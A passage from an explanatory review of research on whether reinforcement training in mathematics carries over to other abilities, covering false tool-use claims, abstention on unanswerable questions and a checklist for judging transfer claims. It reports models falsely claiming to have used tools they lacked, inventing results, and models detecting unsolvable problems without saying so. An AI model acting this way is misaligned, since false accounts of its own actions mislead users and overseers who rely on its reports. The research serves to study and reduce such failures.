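None of these experiments tested whether a model would admit that it couldn't do something. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025; a different Yin) studied this with *tools*, programs that a model can call to look up the weather or search the web. When told to use a restaurant-address tool that it didn't have, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used it and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

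Before further training, the model's rate of false tool use was 34.8% when it had no tools and 54.7% when it had only an unsuitable one. The researchers then trained it with GRPO on GSM8K, whose problems involve no tools. Both rates rose as its accuracy in mathematics improved.

Training on actual tool tasks had a stronger effect. When the model had to write out its reasoning first, the two rates reached 90.2% and 100%. Without written reasoning, they rose only to 41.4% and 63.6%. The researchers conclude that the reasoning step is most closely associated with the increase. But the model without written reasoning also learned the tool task much less well, which may explain part of the difference.

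*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026), a position paper without new experiments, proposes that training on GSM8K teaches the model always to produce an answer, because right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing, and that the model keeps this habit when it should decline.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) provide evidence for this account in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 40,000 competition problems, it declined to answer only 8% of unanswerable mathematics problems and 9% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. When they repeated the training with 10% of the problems altered to be unanswerable and rewarded "I don't know" on those, the model declined 85% and 99% respectively, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%.

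So abstention learned in mathematics can carry over to factual questions. But while the mathematics tests included answerable problems, the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. The method hardly worked on a smaller model specialised in mathematics, which still declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems.

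Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of questions in *AbstentionBench*, including one about how much medicine to give a dog whose weight the owner hasn't mentioned. In Tülu 3, a model with published versions from each stage of training, abstention fell after the RLVR stage. Two other models, fine-tuned on written reasoning, abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning before giving a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can internally recognize an unsolvable problem without saying so. The models therefore seem to fail partly because they don't report problems they can detect, and Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention with better instructions.

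### What large models add

Controlled experiments on large models are scarce because they are expensive. *The Reasoning Trap* instead compares released versions of large models. When no tools were available, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) falsely claimed to use one in 10.8% of cases, compared with 17.6% for its reasoning counterpart, R1. For Kimi K2 (about a trillion parameters), the rate was 1.0% for the ordinary version and 4.4% for the reasoning version. So the increase also appears in large models, though they made this mistake far less often than the small Qwen model. Each pair differs in more than mathematics training, so the comparison can't show whether that training caused the increase.

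DeepSeek's results for R1 fit the Riverside findings. R1's AlpacaEval score rose far more in the final training stage, which added preference-based reward models, than in the stage that used only checkable problems. None of these studies tested the leading products of 2026.

### Why the studies disagree

The starting models differ. A base model that rambles can improve at almost everything by learning to answer and stop, while a model that has already learned long reasoning has less room to improve and more ability that training could damage. Results can still differ when the starting models are similar. *When Domains Interact* (2026) also used Qwen3-4B-Base and 5,000 problems per subject, but found that training in other areas easily disturbed performance in mathematics and science. Those other areas included logic and puzzles but not chat.

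*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that, among mathematics, code, database queries and general reasoning, mathematics was the best area to train on for gains in the others. It also reports that models trained on one area and tested on another improved on the base model in nine of twelve cases. All four areas have checkable answers, so the result does not rule out poor transfer to conversation.

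The details of the reward also matter, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments on bluffing. Researchers can therefore find that a model abstains less after training if they reward only right answers, but more if they also reward "I don't know."

Researchers often mean different things when they call a model reliable or generally better. They may mean that it answers science questions more accurately, writes replies that a judge prefers, or admits when it has no suitable tool. Training in mathematics can improve the first two and worsen the third, so studies that seem to contradict each other may all be right.

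### Checking a claim of transfer

A reader can ask these questions about any claim that training in mathematics improved a model's other work:

1. Did the compared models start from the same version and receive the same amount of training?
2. Did the researchers change the prompts and the reward separately?
3. Did the starting model score at least as well as guessing? If not, the gain may be mostly a matter of answer format.
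4. What other work did they test? Better code is poor evidence of better legal advice.
5. Who judged the open-ended replies, and how much of the gap remained with a judge from another company or with human readers?
6. Did they count wrong answers and abstentions separately, on both answerable and unanswerable questions?
7. Is the gain larger than the difference between two runs of the same training?
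8. Does it also appear in another family of models, and in one about as large as the product in question?
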